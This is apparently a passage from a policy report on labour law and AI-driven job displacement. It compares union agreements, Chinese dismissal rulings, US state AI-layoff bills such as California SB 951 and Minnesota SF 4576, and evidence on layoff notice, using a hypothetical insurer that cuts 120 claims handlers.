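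The survey doesn't refute this, because it covered passenger counters, electronic fares, satellite positioning and similar equipment, little of which replaces a driver. IFP's best evidence is also weak. IFP points out that driverless trains run where section 13(c) doesn't interfere, as on Honolulu's new line and airport shuttles. But new lines have no drivers to displace, so they would be easier to automate under any law. Converting an old line also costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

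Two of IFP's cases show how the condition can go wrong. In 1980, a transit agency in Eugene, Oregon, wanted federal money to have a contractor refurbish old buses. The union objected on behalf of the agency's mechanics, the Department withheld certification, and the agency eventually changed the project, losing an estimated $500,000 in savings. In Miami, an automated downtown line replaced bus routes in 1986, and the section 13(c) agreement guaranteed the bus drivers jobs on the new system. Nobody was laid off, but the line was overstaffed. IFP would replace case-by-case certification with a fixed list of protections, such as severance and retraining, and a deadline of perhaps 180 days. Employers could then calculate the cost before starting a project, and the protections would cover workers rather than preserve particular jobs.

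### A union contract

A union can trade its consent for money or security. The best-known example is the Mechanization and Modernization Agreement of 1960 between West Coast dockworkers and their employers. The union gave up work rules that had required extra men and repeated handling of cargo. In return, employers agreed to pay about $29 million over five and a half years into a fund for early retirement, death and disability benefits, and a weekly pay guarantee. They also promised not to lay off fully registered dockworkers. Joint committees handled disputes, and arbitrators settled those the committees couldn't.

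The pay guarantee was never needed, because cargo traffic grew. This makes the agreement a better example of how to buy consent than of how to support people after a layoff. The agreement also left out casual workers and those with a lower grade of registration, who already had the least security.

The meatpacking company Armour tried something closer to a transition obligation. In 1959 it agreed with two unions to set up an automation fund of up to $500,000 to study and help workers affected by modernisation and plant closures. A joint committee with a neutral chairman ran the fund. When Armour closed its Oklahoma City plant in 1960, more than 400 people lost their jobs. About 170 applied for retraining, but testers judged only about 60 suitable. Retraining disappointed the committee because it could do little for older workers with limited schooling when few local employers wanted them.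 The fund was also small for a company whose closures affected thousands of people.

The Paris metro had better results because it had other jobs to offer. Its operator, RATP, decided in 2004 to run Line 1 without drivers, which would eliminate about 250 posts. According to IFP, under a 2007 agreement with the majority union, RATP moved 200 drivers to other lines on the same pay, benefits and status, and trained 42 as control-room supervisors at higher pay. RATP stopped hiring drivers for the line at the outset and let retirements reduce the number further. It finished the conversion in 2012 with no layoffs and no major strike, even though the CGT, the most militant union, had refused to sign the agreement. The CGT has since asked RATP to offer the same protections in future projects.

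The hypothetical insurer could copy the hiring freeze and offer its handlers other vacancies. But it is cutting 30% of the staff at one site, and it may have few vacancies elsewhere if AI is also reducing staff at its other offices.

Recent US contracts take different approaches. The Culinary Union's 2023 agreements with the large Las Vegas casino companies give workers who lose their jobs to technology, including AI, $2,000 in severance per year of service. They also provide advance notice of new technology and a chance to move to another role. The claims handler with eight years' service would receive $16,000, a third of the estimated five-year loss. The East Coast dockworkers' 2025 contract focuses on preventing the loss by barring fully automated terminals and requiring employers to agree on staffing with the union before they introduce certain new equipment. Such a clause can be worth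 far more than severance to people who already have the jobs, but it lets them block a change that would benefit everyone else.

### The legality of the dismissal

Chinese courts have begun to decide whether an employer may dismiss someone because AI can do the job. Under Article 40 of the Labour Contract Law, an employer can end a contract with 30 days' notice, or an extra month's pay, when a "major change in objective circumstances" makes the contract impossible to perform. The employer must first try to agree with the worker on a change to the contract. If a court finds the dismissal unlawful, the employer owes twice the normal severance under Article 87.

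EHangzhou's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case* (2026) describes the most widely reported case. A worker named Zhou earned 25,000 yuan a month checking the output of language models for a technology company in Hangzhou. When AI took over the work, the company offered him a lower-level job at 15,000 yuan. He refused, and the company ended his contract and offered him 311,695 yuan. Zhou sought more through arbitration and won. The company sued, lost in a district court, and lost again on appeal. The appeal court reasoned that a major change usually means something like a relocation or merger, that the company hadn't shown the contract to be impossible to perform, and that a 40% pay cut wasn't a reasonable alternative.

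Fortune (2026) reports that the court declared in a separate statement that companies can't unilaterally lay off workers or cut their pay because of technological progress. Arbitrators in Beijing had reasoned similarly about a map-data worker, as Pak (2026) reports in *A tech worker in China is laid off and replaced by AI*. They ruled that adopting AI was the company's own business choice, not an event beyond its control, and that dismissal shifted the cost of that choice to the worker.

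Two later rulings are more useful to a drafter because they show what an employer would have to prove. A Guangzhou company abolished a graphic designer's post, saying AI could do the work, and paid about 41,000 yuan in severance and pay in lieu of notice. The courts ordered it to pay roughly 35,000 more. The company had talked to the designer about leaving, but couldn't prove that it had offered the new design job it had created. According to 赵, 陈 and 张 (2026), *“岗位被AI取代”不是违法解雇的挡箭牌！广州法院判了*, a judge of the appeal court explained that replacement by AI doesn't automatically fail the test. The judge said a court should ask whether the technology's effect on that occupation was unforeseeable, irresistible and beyond the employer's control, whether the work had gone for good, and whether training or a transfer could have kept the person employed.

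A company in Yantai replaced Kang, a cashier with nine years' service, with an automated finance system. Its documents proved that it had decided to reorganise, but not that the new system made it necessary to remove his post, and other finance staff were still working there. The company had judged Kang unfit for its vacancies before any discussion, then told him that it wouldn't pursue a transfer. Its own union objected. The court awarded Kang 78,000 yuan on top of what the company had paid, the local news site 水母网 reported in *借口岗位被智能系统替代辞退员工* (2026).

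Under these rulings, employers can still replace workers with AI, but it is expensive if they don't first try to retrain or reassign the worker. Normal Chinese severance is a month's pay for each year of service, with limits for high earners. At that rate, the insurer would owe its handler, who has eight years of service, $40,000 for a lawful dismissal and $80,000 for an unlawful one. The larger sum exceeds the estimated five-year loss, but the worker may have to go through arbitration and two courts to get it.

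The cases also don't settle what would happen to 120 people at once. Chinese law has a separate procedure for cutting 20 or more workers, or at least 10% of the staff. The employer must explain the plan to the union or all staff 30 days ahead, listen to their views and report to the labour authorities. The column *观察｜AI时代，不敢裁员也不愿招聘* (斯凯有话说, 2026) argues that many companies now avoid dismissals by freezing graduate hiring, cutting contractors and leaving vacancies unfilled. This is commentary rather than measurement, but a rule about dismissal doesn't help someone who was never hired. The column also reports that Zhou, despite an award of 260,000 yuan, still had no job more than a year later.

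### The usual hook for AI

An insurer that wants to merge needs a regulator's approval, and the regulator could require protection for workers as a condition. The insurer generally needs no permit to put AI software in its claims department. Lawmakers could require one, but an agency would then have to review ordinary office software and decide which updates need a permit. These reviews would delay tools that displace no workers as well as tools that displace some.

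Conditions attached to public money reach further. If the insurer processes claims for a state health plan, the state can write a transition obligation into that contract, and a city that offers tax breaks for an office can do the same. Section 13(c) suggests fixing such terms in advance, with a deadline for approval. However, the terms would not cover an employer that takes no public money, and an employer with a small government contract might give it up if the obligation covered its whole workforce.

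Union contracts offer the most precise terms because people who know the work can negotiate them. But only about 7% of US private-sector workers have one, and the claims staff in the hypothetical example probably don't, so a legislature can't rely on bargaining to protect most workers. Works councils in Europe, which represent staff inside a company, give workers a voice without a union contract, but the US has no general equivalent.

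The remaining option is to attach the condition to the layoff. An employer that dismisses 120 people couldn't avoid the condition by building or renting its software instead of buying it. The WARN Act already attaches a duty to large layoffs, and recent state bills on AI job cuts build on the same event. A legislature could go further and keep the insurer liable for wages until it has given notice and paid what it owes. The handlers could then claim those wages even without the support of a union or a regulator.

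A duty triggered by layoffs can take effect late. A merger review takes place before jobs are cut, but a layoff may come months after the insurer has bought the system and reorganized the work around it. By then, the handlers can bargain over money but have little chance of changing the plan. The duty also misses jobs that disappear through resignations and retirements. To cover those losses, a drafter could require the insurer to consult staff when it decides to buy the system, and to make the larger payments when it dismisses someone.

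## Defining which job losses count

If layoffs trigger an employer's duty to provide transition support, the rule must specify how large the employer must be, how many jobs must be cut and over what period, whether an unfilled vacancy counts, and how much of the loss AI must have caused. Causation is the hardest to settle because employers hold most of the evidence and rarely cut jobs for a single reason.

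### The test of cause in Trade Adjustment Assistance

The longest US record of a rule defining which job losses count comes from Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA). Under the 1962 law, tariff cuts had to be the major cause of a rise in imports, and those imports had to be the major cause of the layoffs. In more than six years, officials considered 26 petitions and approved none. In 1974 Congress dropped the link to tariff cuts and required only that imports had "contributed importantly" to the layoffs. Officials approved 65% of petitions in the late 1970s and 81% in 1980, but fewer than 15% in 1981 and 1982.

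The new wording explains much of the rise in the approval rate, but not all of the later fall can be the result of a change in wording. President Reagan, who wanted a smaller programme, took office in January 1981, and Congress didn't tighten the law until August. If officials had kept approving four petitions in five until then, the rate for the year could hardly have been below 15%. Some of the drop may reflect weaker petitions. Even so, a drafter who writes "contributed importantly" or "in substantial part" leaves much of the decision to whoever applies the words.

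Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) still reached relatively few workers under the looser test. In ten years at its 2004–2006 pace, it would have covered 1.3 million workers hurt by imports from any country, but Chinese imports alone may have eliminated two million jobs.

A test for whether AI caused a job loss would be harder to apply. TAA officials could consult customs records to see how much of a product entered the country, but no agency keeps comparable records of the work AI does in offices. A factory also had little reason to deny that imports had hurt it, because TAA cost the employer nothing, but an insurer that would owe money to staff replaced by AI has a good reason to deny that AI replaced them.

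### How many jobs, and how fast

Size thresholds can accidentally exclude a large layoff, even though they look simpler than a test based on cause. The federal WARN Act covers employers with at least 100 full-time employees. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 951* (2026), an analysis of a California bill on AI layoffs, a layoff of 50 to 499 full-time employees within 30 days requires notice under the Act only if it affects at least 33% of the full-time staff at the site. A layoff of 500 or more requires notice regardless of the percentage.

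The hypothetical insurer is dismissing 120 of 400 people, or 30%. That is 12 fewer than the 132 dismissals that would require notice, although 120 would be enough at a site with 360 staff. The Act has a separate rule for closures, which applies from 50 job losses and treats the shutdown of an "operating unit" within a site as a closure. The insurer probably has to give notice if the 120 handlers make up the whole motor-claims unit, but it doesn't have to if it cuts every team by 30%.

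California's version, Cal-WARN, avoids this problem. It covers sites with 75 or more employees, including part-timers, and applies to any layoff of 50 or more people within 30 days, regardless of their share of the staff. The insurer's 120 dismissals would qualify if they happened together.

Job losses from automation may be spread over time. An insurer could move one type of claim at a time to an AI system, starting with cracked windscreens and ending with disputed injuries, and dismiss ten people a month. After a year it would have cut all 120 posts without coming near a threshold of 50 in any 30 days. The Minnesota bill and the first versions of California's bill therefore counted losses over 12 months.

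A longer window also creates a problem, because an employer may not know in January that it will pass the threshold in October. By October, it is too late to give notice to the workers who left in January. The employer can still pay them, so a drafter could require retrospective payments once the total reaches the threshold.

### How California's bill shrank

Senator Eloise Gómez Reyes wrote California's SB 951, which the California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored. *SB 951* (2026), by the Senate Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement, describes the bill as it stood in March 2026. The bill required employers to give 90 days' notice before AI or other automation eliminated the jobs of at least 25 workers or 25% of the workforce, whichever was fewer, within 12 months. It applied to employers of any size and counted independent contractors. Employers with 100 or more workers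 couldn't dismiss the affected people during the 90 days, and those with more than 100 had to give them a "right of first bid" on other openings. The bill also required employers to notify the state if they permanently stopped hiring for an occupation because of AI.

A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce found faults in the bill that a drafter should take seriously. The bill appeared to apply even if every affected worker moved to another post and nobody lost a job. Its bar on dismissal had no exception for misconduct. It also required employers to name the AI system and its supplier and explain why they were using it, which the coalition said could reveal business plans to competitors.

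The digests in CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026) show that successive versions of the bill became narrower. The notice period fell from 90 days to 60, and the window from 12 months to 30 days. By late June, the threshold had doubled from 25 workers to 50, and the test of cause had changed from "in whole or primarily" to "in whole".

That last change would have left the bill covering almost no layoffs. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group, a business association that opposed the bill, pointed out that employers had filed more than 160 layoff notices in New York since that state began asking about AI, and had attributed none solely to AI. It said it was nearly impossible to establish that AI had caused a layoff "in whole." The Assembly committee's staff agreed, and Reyes accepted an amendment that broadened the bill to cover layoffs caused "in whole or in substantial part" by AI.

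The same round of amendments moved the layoff rules into Cal-WARN. The committee had worried that some employers would otherwise owe different notices to employees and contractors in the same layoff. But the right of first bid and the bar on dismissal did not fit in Cal-WARN, so the amendments removed both. Later in the summer, the legislature dropped the notice of hiring stops and instead ordered a state report on AI and hiring by 1 January 2028. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 30 September 2026.

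The signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026), adds information to a notice that employers already had to give. The employer must state how many layoffs are substantially due to AI or other automation, which occupations and places they affect, which job functions the technology will take over, and what type of system it is. It no longer has to name the supplier. A state agency publishes summaries. The thresholds, the 60-day notice period and the penalties stay the same, according to the law firm Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*. The 120 handlers would learn more about the software replacing them, but the insurer would owe them no extra time, pay or training.

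The statute could cause trouble because it doesn't define "substantial part" and keeps Cal-WARN's old definition of a layoff as a separation "for lack of funds or lack of work". The hypothetical insurer has plenty of both, so its job cuts might not count as layoffs. A court would probably decide that a handler lacks work once software does it, since the 2026 amendment would otherwise make little sense. Someone drafting a new law can include replacement by technology in the definition of a layoff.

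Sources disagree about when SB 951 takes effect. Giella gives July 2027. The signed text sets no starting date for the new notice content, and most California laws without one take effect on 1 January of the following year, which would be 2027. The California Legislature's *SB 951* (2026), a fiscal analysis of an earlier version, gave the same January date. The July date may belong to SB 947, a law on automated dismissal decisions. Newsom signed that law the same day, and it starts on 1 July 2027, according to Employment Practices Solutions' *No Robo Bosses (SB 947)* (2026). An employer planning layoffs for early 2027 would be safer assuming that SB 951 applies from January.

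### Minnesota's broader duty

The Minnesota Legislature's *SF 4576* (2026) comes much closer to a full transition obligation. Employers with the equivalent of 50 or more full-time staff in the state would have to give 90 days' notice before AI or other automation, "in whole or in substantial part", displaced ten employees or 10% of a unit, whichever was less. During those 90 days, each affected worker would keep their job or receive equivalent wages, and could take a state-approved retraining course at the employer's expense.

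For the invented insurer, 90 days of wages come to about $14,800 per handler, or $1.8 million for all 120. The $14,800 is less than a third of the $48,000 a handler might lose over five years. The wage figures also overstate the extra cost to the insurer, which still gets work from anyone it keeps on. The notice and the "transitional employment period" cover the same 90 days, so the period adds training and protection from dismissal without just cause, but no extra time.

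The low threshold covers gradual cuts well. Dismissing ten workers in a month would trigger the duty, as would dismissing one a month once the total reached ten. But 10% of a small unit can be less than one person. If the insurer automates one job in a post room of eight, it owes that worker 90 days' pay and a course. The bill doesn't define a unit, so employers and workers would have reason to argue over what counts as one.

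Other parts of the bill need redrafting. It defines "employment loss" to include long layoffs, halved hours and the conversion of a human task to an automated one, but doesn't use the term anywhere else. It also exempts an employer "if the displaced worker transitions" to a position with similar pay and benefits, without specifying whether the new position must be with the same employer, or whether moving one handler would excuse the insurer from its duties to the other 119.

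The House companion, HF 4369, had a different trigger as its sponsor presented it. Employers would have to give 90 days' notice before deploying technology that "could displace jobs", according to the Minnesota House of Representatives' *Workers could be shielded from AI-related job loss*. This would warn the handlers while the insurer could still change its plans. But a lot of office software could displace somebody, and employers might send so many warnings that workers stopped reading them.

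Neither version appears to have become law. The House committee heard the bill and took no action. The Minnesota Legislature's records show that a Senate committee approved an amended version on 7 April 2026 and sent it to a second committee, and they list no later step. The state's constitution requires regular sessions to end in May, so the bill almost certainly died in the second committee.

### Disclosure without a duty

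New York added a question about AI to its layoff notices in 2025. Giella reports that no employer filed a notice citing AI in the following year. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer whom Giella interviewed, attributes this to a lack of clear guidance about what counts and whether employers must answer.

The notice thresholds may explain some of the silence. New York requires notice of a mass layoff only if it affects a third of a site's staff or at least 250 people. The hypothetical insurer could dismiss its 120 handlers in New York without filing a notice, unless it was closing a whole unit.

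Connecticut's Public Act 26-15, which took effect in October 2026, uses a looser test. As Giella describes it, employers that issue WARN notices must address whether the job cuts are connected to AI or other technological change. "Connected to" covers more than "in substantial part", and a cautious employer might disclose AI's role in almost any restructuring. Layoffs too small or too gradual to require a WARN notice also require no disclosure.

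New York's legislature has since tried to require disclosure that doesn't depend on layoffs. In June 2026 it passed a bill that would make businesses with more than 50 employees report each year on how AI affects their hiring and business practices, according to the Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026). The bill's sponsors were still urging Governor Kathy Hochul to sign it in late August, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026).

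The main federal proposal, the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, would also collect reports but provide nothing to the workers counted in them. Senators Mark Warner and Josh Hawley introduced it in November 2025, and three House members introduced a version in June 2026. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Is AI Killing Jobs?*, employers would tell the Department of Labor every quarter how many layoffs, new hires, retrained workers and unfilled positions were "substantially" due to AI.

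A bipartisan House draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, could matter more to state drafters because it would override state AI laws. The employment law firm Fisher Phillips wrote in *Congress Proposes First Comprehensive Federal AI Framework* that the draft would also directly affect how employers manage layoffs. The firm predicted that Congress would not advance it before the August recess.

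The table shows what each measure would require of the invented insurer. It assumes that the insurer spreads the cuts across its claims teams without closing any unit, that AI's role in the cuts meets each measure's test of cause, and that the Clarity Act covers an employer of this size.

| Measure | 120 dismissed at once | Ten dismissed a month | 120 posts left unfilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal WARN Act | nothing | nothing | nothing |
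| California's SB 951, March 2026 | 90 days' notice, no dismissals meanwhile, first bid on openings | the same | notice to the state if hiring stops for good |
| California's SB 951 as signed | 60 days' notice with details of the AI system | nothing | nothing |
| Minnesota's SF 4576 | 90 days' notice and pay, retraining | the same | probably nothing |
| Clarity Act | quarterly report | quarterly report | quarterly report |

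Cutting posts by not replacing people who leave can take longer than dismissing staff, but perhaps not much longer. If 10% of the claims staff leave each year, the insurer can shed 120 posts in about three years without dismissing anyone. Even California's abandoned hiring notice might not have covered this. It applied only when an employer permanently ended hiring for a position, and an insurer that cuts its hiring from 40 handlers a year to one has not ended it.

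When an employer automates work instead of filling or creating a post, no worker is displaced, so severance or wage insurance would have no recipient. The people who lose out are potential applicants who never learn that the job would have existed. A condition on deployment can require the employer to report the lost posts or pay into a fund for jobseekers, but no one can identify the individuals to compensate.

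### When AI is one cause among several

Suppose that the insurer is also losing customers, and that its claims fall by 10% in the year it installs the AI system. With the old methods it would need 360 handlers. With the system it needs 280, so it still cuts 120 posts. The number of handlers it needs is

$$n = \frac{V}{a}$$

where $V$ is the amount of work, measured in handlers under the old methods, and $a$ is how much each handler produces compared with before. Here $V$ is 360 and $a$ is about 1.29.

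If the customers leave first, their departure removes 40 of the 400 posts and AI removes another 80. If AI comes first, it removes 89 posts and the lost customers account for only 31. The order matters because each cause removes a share of whatever posts remain, so nine posts can't be attributed to either cause alone. Better records wouldn't settle the matter, because both calculations use the same facts.

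In this version, AI's share of the job losses meets a "primarily" or "substantial part" test but not an "in whole" test. If claims had fallen by 25% instead, AI would account for between 20 and 27 of the 120 posts. That share would not meet the "primarily" test, and lawyers could argue for months over whether roughly a fifth is "substantial".

The figures also count posts, so even if everyone agreed that AI accounted for exactly 80 of the 120 losses, no one could tell which 80 handlers had lost their jobs to it. A law that entitles individuals to money therefore has to treat the group as a whole, and the outcome depends heavily on its wording. Under Minnesota's terms, all 120 would get about $14,800 each if a court found AI's part substantial, and otherwise none would get anything.

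A drafter can soften a yes-or-no test by scaling the payment to AI's estimated share in causing the job losses. Everyone would then receive something, and a mistake in the estimate would matter less. But the parties would have to agree on a number, which would depend on the insurer's own forecasts of claims and productivity.

### Who decides the cause

Asking employers is the easiest way to learn about their decisions, but their answers depend on the audience. Employers attributed more than 142,000 announced job cuts across the US to AI in the first eleven months of 2026, yet no official layoff notice in New York cited it over a full year. In a Resume.org survey cited by the Assembly committee, 59% of US hiring managers said they emphasised AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it "plays better with stakeholders". Announcements probably overstate AI's role and official notices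 probably understate it, though the two cover different employers and periods. Employers would have more reason to leave AI out if citing it led to a $1.8 million bill.

*How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts*, from the AI policy research institute GovAI, reviews six federal bills introduced in the year to March 2026, which concentrate on collecting data and supporting training. It treats as an open question whether anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI or identify the workers likely to be displaced. The doubt about attribution applies to the Clarity Act's reports and to every test of cause in the state measures. The doubt about identifying workers weakens the case for another popular way to define which losses count, a list of exposed occupations.

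With a list, anyone dismissed from a listed job would qualify, whatever the employer's explanation. The hypothetical insurer would know its bill in advance, and the handlers could check the list themselves. But exposure measures only what AI could do, so the list wouldn't show why a particular employer cut a job. A report by North Star Policy Action and the University of St. Thomas, presented at the Minnesota House hearing, found that generative AI could automate more than half the tasks in 31% of the state's jobs, held by 813,000 workers. A list of those jobs would cover many people who lose their jobs for ordinary reasons. It would also exclude warehouse staff replaced by robots, and officials would have to revise it often as AI improves.

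An official could investigate each layoff instead, as the Department of Labor did under TAA. Investigators can demand purchase contracts, staffing plans and emails that workers never see. But TAA's approval rates show that the results can vary widely, and a displaced worker needs money during the investigation.

It matters a great deal who has to prove why a job was lost. A drafter could place the burden on the employer, as the US railway merger conditions do, by presuming that AI caused any large layoff within, say, a year of installing a system that does the same work. Evidence of lost customers could rebut this presumption. Small software updates would create disputes over when the year began, but the employer, which holds the records, would at least have to produce them.

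Dropping the test of cause would remove most of these disputes. The obligation would apply to any layoff above the threshold, whether it followed a new AI system, a lost contract or a merger. It would cover far more people, since employers blamed AI for only about a fifth of the job cuts they announced in 2026. Some supporters will object that a general charge on layoffs no longer singles out automation, but the economic case for singling it out supports only a small surcharge.

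For notice and basic support, the number of dismissals alone is the better trigger. A threshold of fifty dismissals at a site within 12 months, with no percentage test, would cover the invented insurer whether it dismisses workers all at once or over a year. If a legislature insists on an extra charge for automation, the presumption is the most workable way to decide who owes it, and employers would have less reason to contest a small charge.

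Legislators still need to know how many jobs AI is removing. At a Senate hearing in July 2026, the labour economist Liya Palagashvili testified that early evidence did not yet show broad job losses from AI (Palagashvili, 2026, *The Impact of AI on the Workforce*). According to the Office of Senator Banks (2026), she suggested linking employers' survey answers to their actual hiring and wages. Another witness, Carol Rogers of the Indiana Business Research Center, asked for standard definitions so that figures from different sources could be compared.

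Employers would report such data more honestly if their answers didn't determine what they owed. An insurer that must support its 120 handlers either way saves nothing by leaving AI off the form, although it might still want to avoid bad publicity.

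## Setting the length of notice

Mandatory notice is a legal duty to tell workers about a layoff a set time before it happens. The federal WARN Act requires 60 days and New York requires 90. Sweden requires one month for recent hires and six months for people with ten years' service. Workers on notice still receive full pay, so they can look for another job before they lose the one they have. The employer gets less effort from them and may have to keep some of them after their work has run out.

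### Why employers stay silent without a mandate

The hypothetical insurer will plan its cut of 120 claims handlers months ahead. If it tells them early, some will slow down or spend work time applying for other jobs, and the insurer bears that cost. The handlers get the benefit, which is a shorter gap between jobs or a better next job. Cederlöf, Fredriksson and colleagues (2025) base their case for a mandate on this mismatch in *Mandatory Notice of Layoff, Job Search, and Efficiency*. In their model, a firm learns privately that a worker's output is about to fall. Without a law, it never gives notice, even when the warning is worth more to the worker than it costs the firm.

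Under a mandate, the firm can give notice, pay the worker to go without it, or put off the layoff. If wages are fixed, it picks whichever costs least:

$$\min\{\alpha y,\ \sigma,\ w-(1-z)y\}$$

Here $y$ is the worker's normal output, and $\alpha$ is the share of it that the firm loses once the worker knows about the layoff. The value of notice to the worker is $\sigma$, which equals the severance (a lump sum paid at the end of the job) that would persuade the worker to give up notice. The wage is $w$, and output is about to fall by a share $z$, so the last term is the loss from keeping a worker whose output no longer covers their wage.

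Suppose notice would cost the insurer $5,500 in lost work from one handler. A handler who already has an offer elsewhere might value notice at only $4,000, and both sides would then prefer a payment of $5,000 and no notice. If the handler values notice at $8,000, buying it out costs more than giving it, so the insurer gives notice. Cederlöf and colleagues count such buyouts as efficient because notice then goes only to workers who gain more from it than it costs. Severance only transfers money, while postponing the layoff is wasteful because the worker could be producing more in another job.

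### What longer notice did in Sweden

Many Swedish collective agreements for private-sector white-collar staff add six months' notice for people over 55 with at least ten years' service. People dismissed just before and just after turning 55 are otherwise much alike, so a jump in their outcomes at that age probably comes from the extra entitlement. Cederlöf and colleagues used this cutoff to study 10,275 workers aged 52 to 58 who received notice between 2005 and 2016. Those just under 55 got 6.7 months' notice on average, and those just over 55 got 2.6 months more. The difference is well below six months because many workers lacked the ten years' service and some employers paid severance instead.

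The older group stayed with their old employer 1.3 months longer than the younger group and spent 1.2 months less out of work over the next two years. They started new jobs no later and took a smaller pay cut when they moved, 6.1% instead of 9.3%.

These gains didn't last. Two years after notice, the two groups' wages and earnings were about the same, partly because the under-55s moved up faster once they had found work. On this evidence, longer notice reduces a displaced worker's losses in the first two years but does little about the $9,600 a year that a claims handler might still be losing in year five.

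Severance also jumped at 55, by about 17,000 kronor, or half a month's wage, so the age comparison alone can't show whether longer notice or higher severance helped. Cederlöf and colleagues separated the two effects by using the ages of the other workers in the layoff. Swedish unions negotiate a package for the whole group, and workers under 55 received more severance when more of their dismissed colleagues were over 55. A worker's own age therefore mainly affects notice, while colleagues' ages mainly affect severance. The comparison based on colleagues' ages is less reliable than the one at 55 because layoffs with many older workers may differ in other ways, though earnings before the layoff didn't vary with colleagues' ages.

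Each extra month of notice cut the time out of work by 0.6 months and raised pay in the next job by 1.7%. Severance of 30,000 kronor, about a month's salary, lengthened the time out of work by 1.5 months and did not change later pay. This delay is much longer than earlier research on severance had found, and the estimate covers only people who agreed to a buyout.

Notice seems to work because people find a new job more easily while they still have one. In three comparisons, employed people were 12% to 29% more likely than unemployed people to find a new job for the same amount of searching. They could also hold out for better pay without taking longer to find a job.

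### What it cost Swedish employers

To measure lost effort, Cederlöf and colleagues compared firms that dismissed similar shares of their staff but owed them different amounts of notice. Revenue per worker fell more where people on notice stayed longer. The estimates imply that a worker's productivity drops by 27% to 46% after notice, with an average of 37%.

Employers also kept people too long. To measure the effect, the study used workplaces that had two rounds of layoffs a few months apart. Swedish firms generally dismiss the newest staff first, so the last person dismissed in the first round and the first dismissed in the second were adjacent in seniority. The person who left later lost about 0.29 of a month's earnings for each month of delay.

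For the average worker who crossed the age threshold, the sum in months of pay is

$$1.16 - 0.49 - 0.38 = 0.29$$

The 1.16 is the gain in the worker's earnings, excluding severance. The 0.49 is the effort lost over the extra 1.3 months with the old employer, and the 0.38 is the cost of keeping people too long. The net gain is about 0.3 of a month's earnings, but its standard error is 0.35, so the true figure could easily be zero or slightly negative. *Longer layoff notices boost job quality and cut unemployment, but hurt productivity* (2024), a summary from the Institute for International Economic Studies at Stockholm University, makes the stronger claim that the long-term gains more than compensate for the losses. The Swedish state also gains an estimated 0.41 of a month's wage per worker through higher tax revenue and lower spending on unemployment benefits.

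The study has limits for a US drafter. Its workers were in their fifties, many with long service, and may have had more to gain from a warning than younger staff. It didn't measure whether longer notice discourages hiring. It also compared about seven months' notice with nine, while an American legislature is more likely to be choosing between two months and three.

The buyouts depended on conditions that may not hold elsewhere. The study's online appendix divides firms by the share of their assets held in cash or similar forms. Firms with a large share paid workers over 55 about a month's extra severance. The other firms, about 65% of them, paid hardly any extra, which suggests that some gave notice even where a payment would have been better for both sides. The invented insurer has the cash, but its handlers probably have no union to bargain for them, and a handler worried about rent may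 accept $1,000 for notice worth $8,000. A drafter who allows buyouts could require the worker's written consent and set a minimum price.

### Older North American studies

Research from around the time of the WARN Act found smaller benefits. Ruhm (1992), in *Advance Notice and Postdisplacement Joblessness*, found that notice reduced time without work by only two to five working days. Jones and Kuhn (1995), in *Mandatory Notice and Unemployment*, used records from Ontario and found that short notice could help people avoid a brief spell of unemployment, but even very long notice did little to reduce long-term unemployment.

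Most of this work had to rely on notice that employers chose to give. Employers who give notice may differ from those who don't, and so may their workers. *Advance Notice, Job Search, and Postdisplacement Earnings* (Ruhm, 1994) found that workers who had received the notice that the law now requires earned about 10% more three to five years later. But employers who gave notice often offered job counselling or retraining as well, so Ruhm couldn't tell whether the notice had made the difference. When Ruhm's 1992 paper and Jones and Kuhn tried to correct for this kind of selection, most of the apparent benefit disappeared, though neither study had a comparison as clean as the one the Swedish birthday rule provides.

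Workers with generous notice were more likely to avoid unemployment altogether, but those who did become unemployed stayed unemployed longer. In *A Puzzling Aspect of the Effect of Advance Notice on Unemployment*, Addison and Blackburn (1997) attributed this to earlier studies ignoring the weeks workers spent searching before their jobs ended. Many of those who could find work easily had already found it by then, so counting only the workers who became unemployed made notified workers look slower to find jobs.

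The WARN Act was hard to evaluate because it applied nationwide from 1989, which left no unaffected states for comparison. It also had little visible effect at first on how many workers received notice. Friesen (1997), in *Mandatory Notice and the Jobless Durations of Displaced Workers*, avoided both problems by comparing workers covered by different Canadian legal requirements, regardless of what their employers actually did. Laws requiring notice of large layoffs shortened joblessness after plant closures. This is closer to the Swedish result, and the study's design is better than comparing workers who happened to get notice with those who didn't.

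The newest US estimates use state laws in a similar way. Malik and Rabier (2025), in *A Word of WARN-ing*, studied workers displaced between 1993 and 2019, when seven states adopted their own versions of the Act. They estimate that at least 30 days' notice lowers the chance of any joblessness after a layoff by 4 to 7 percentage points, and by about 9 points among people with no education beyond high school. They found no clear effect on later earnings.

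These numbers are shaky. The state laws raised the share of workers with that much notice by only about four percentage points, and the standard method put the reduction in joblessness at more than 70 points, which Malik and Rabier themselves call implausible. Their preferred figures come from a second method that gives more weight to workers whose notice depended on the law. Fallick, Jacobs and Krolikowski used the same national survey in the Cleveland Fed's *Advance Layoff Notice Provision and the WARN Act* (2024) and saw no clear increase in notice when three large states introduced such laws. If the laws barely changed who got notice, researchers can't learn much from them about the effects of notice.

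The Swedish study deserves the most weight on whether notice helps, but the North American studies give reason to expect smaller benefits in the US. The Swedish study, Jones and Kuhn, and Malik and Rabier all found clearer benefits soon after a layoff than in the longer run.

### The price of 90 days for the insurer

The insurer would pay the handlers $1.8 million for 90 days' notice. How much of that it would lose depends on whether they still have claims to settle. The table assumes that a handler's work is normally worth the wage and uses the Swedish average of 37% for lost effort.

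| Length of notice | Pay for 120 handlers | Lost output if notice ends when the system takes over | Lost output if notice starts when the system takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | $1.2 million | $440,000 | nearly $1.2 million |
| 90 days | $1.8 million | $660,000 | nearly $1.8 million |
| 180 days | $3.6 million | $1.3 million | nearly $3.6 million |

If the insurer gives its 120 handlers 90 days' notice while it still needs them, it loses roughly a third of what it pays them, or between $480,000 and $820,000 on the lowest and highest Swedish estimates. Giving notice then still saves it about $1.1 million compared with waiting until the AI system is settling the claims, when the handlers would be paid for doing almost nothing.

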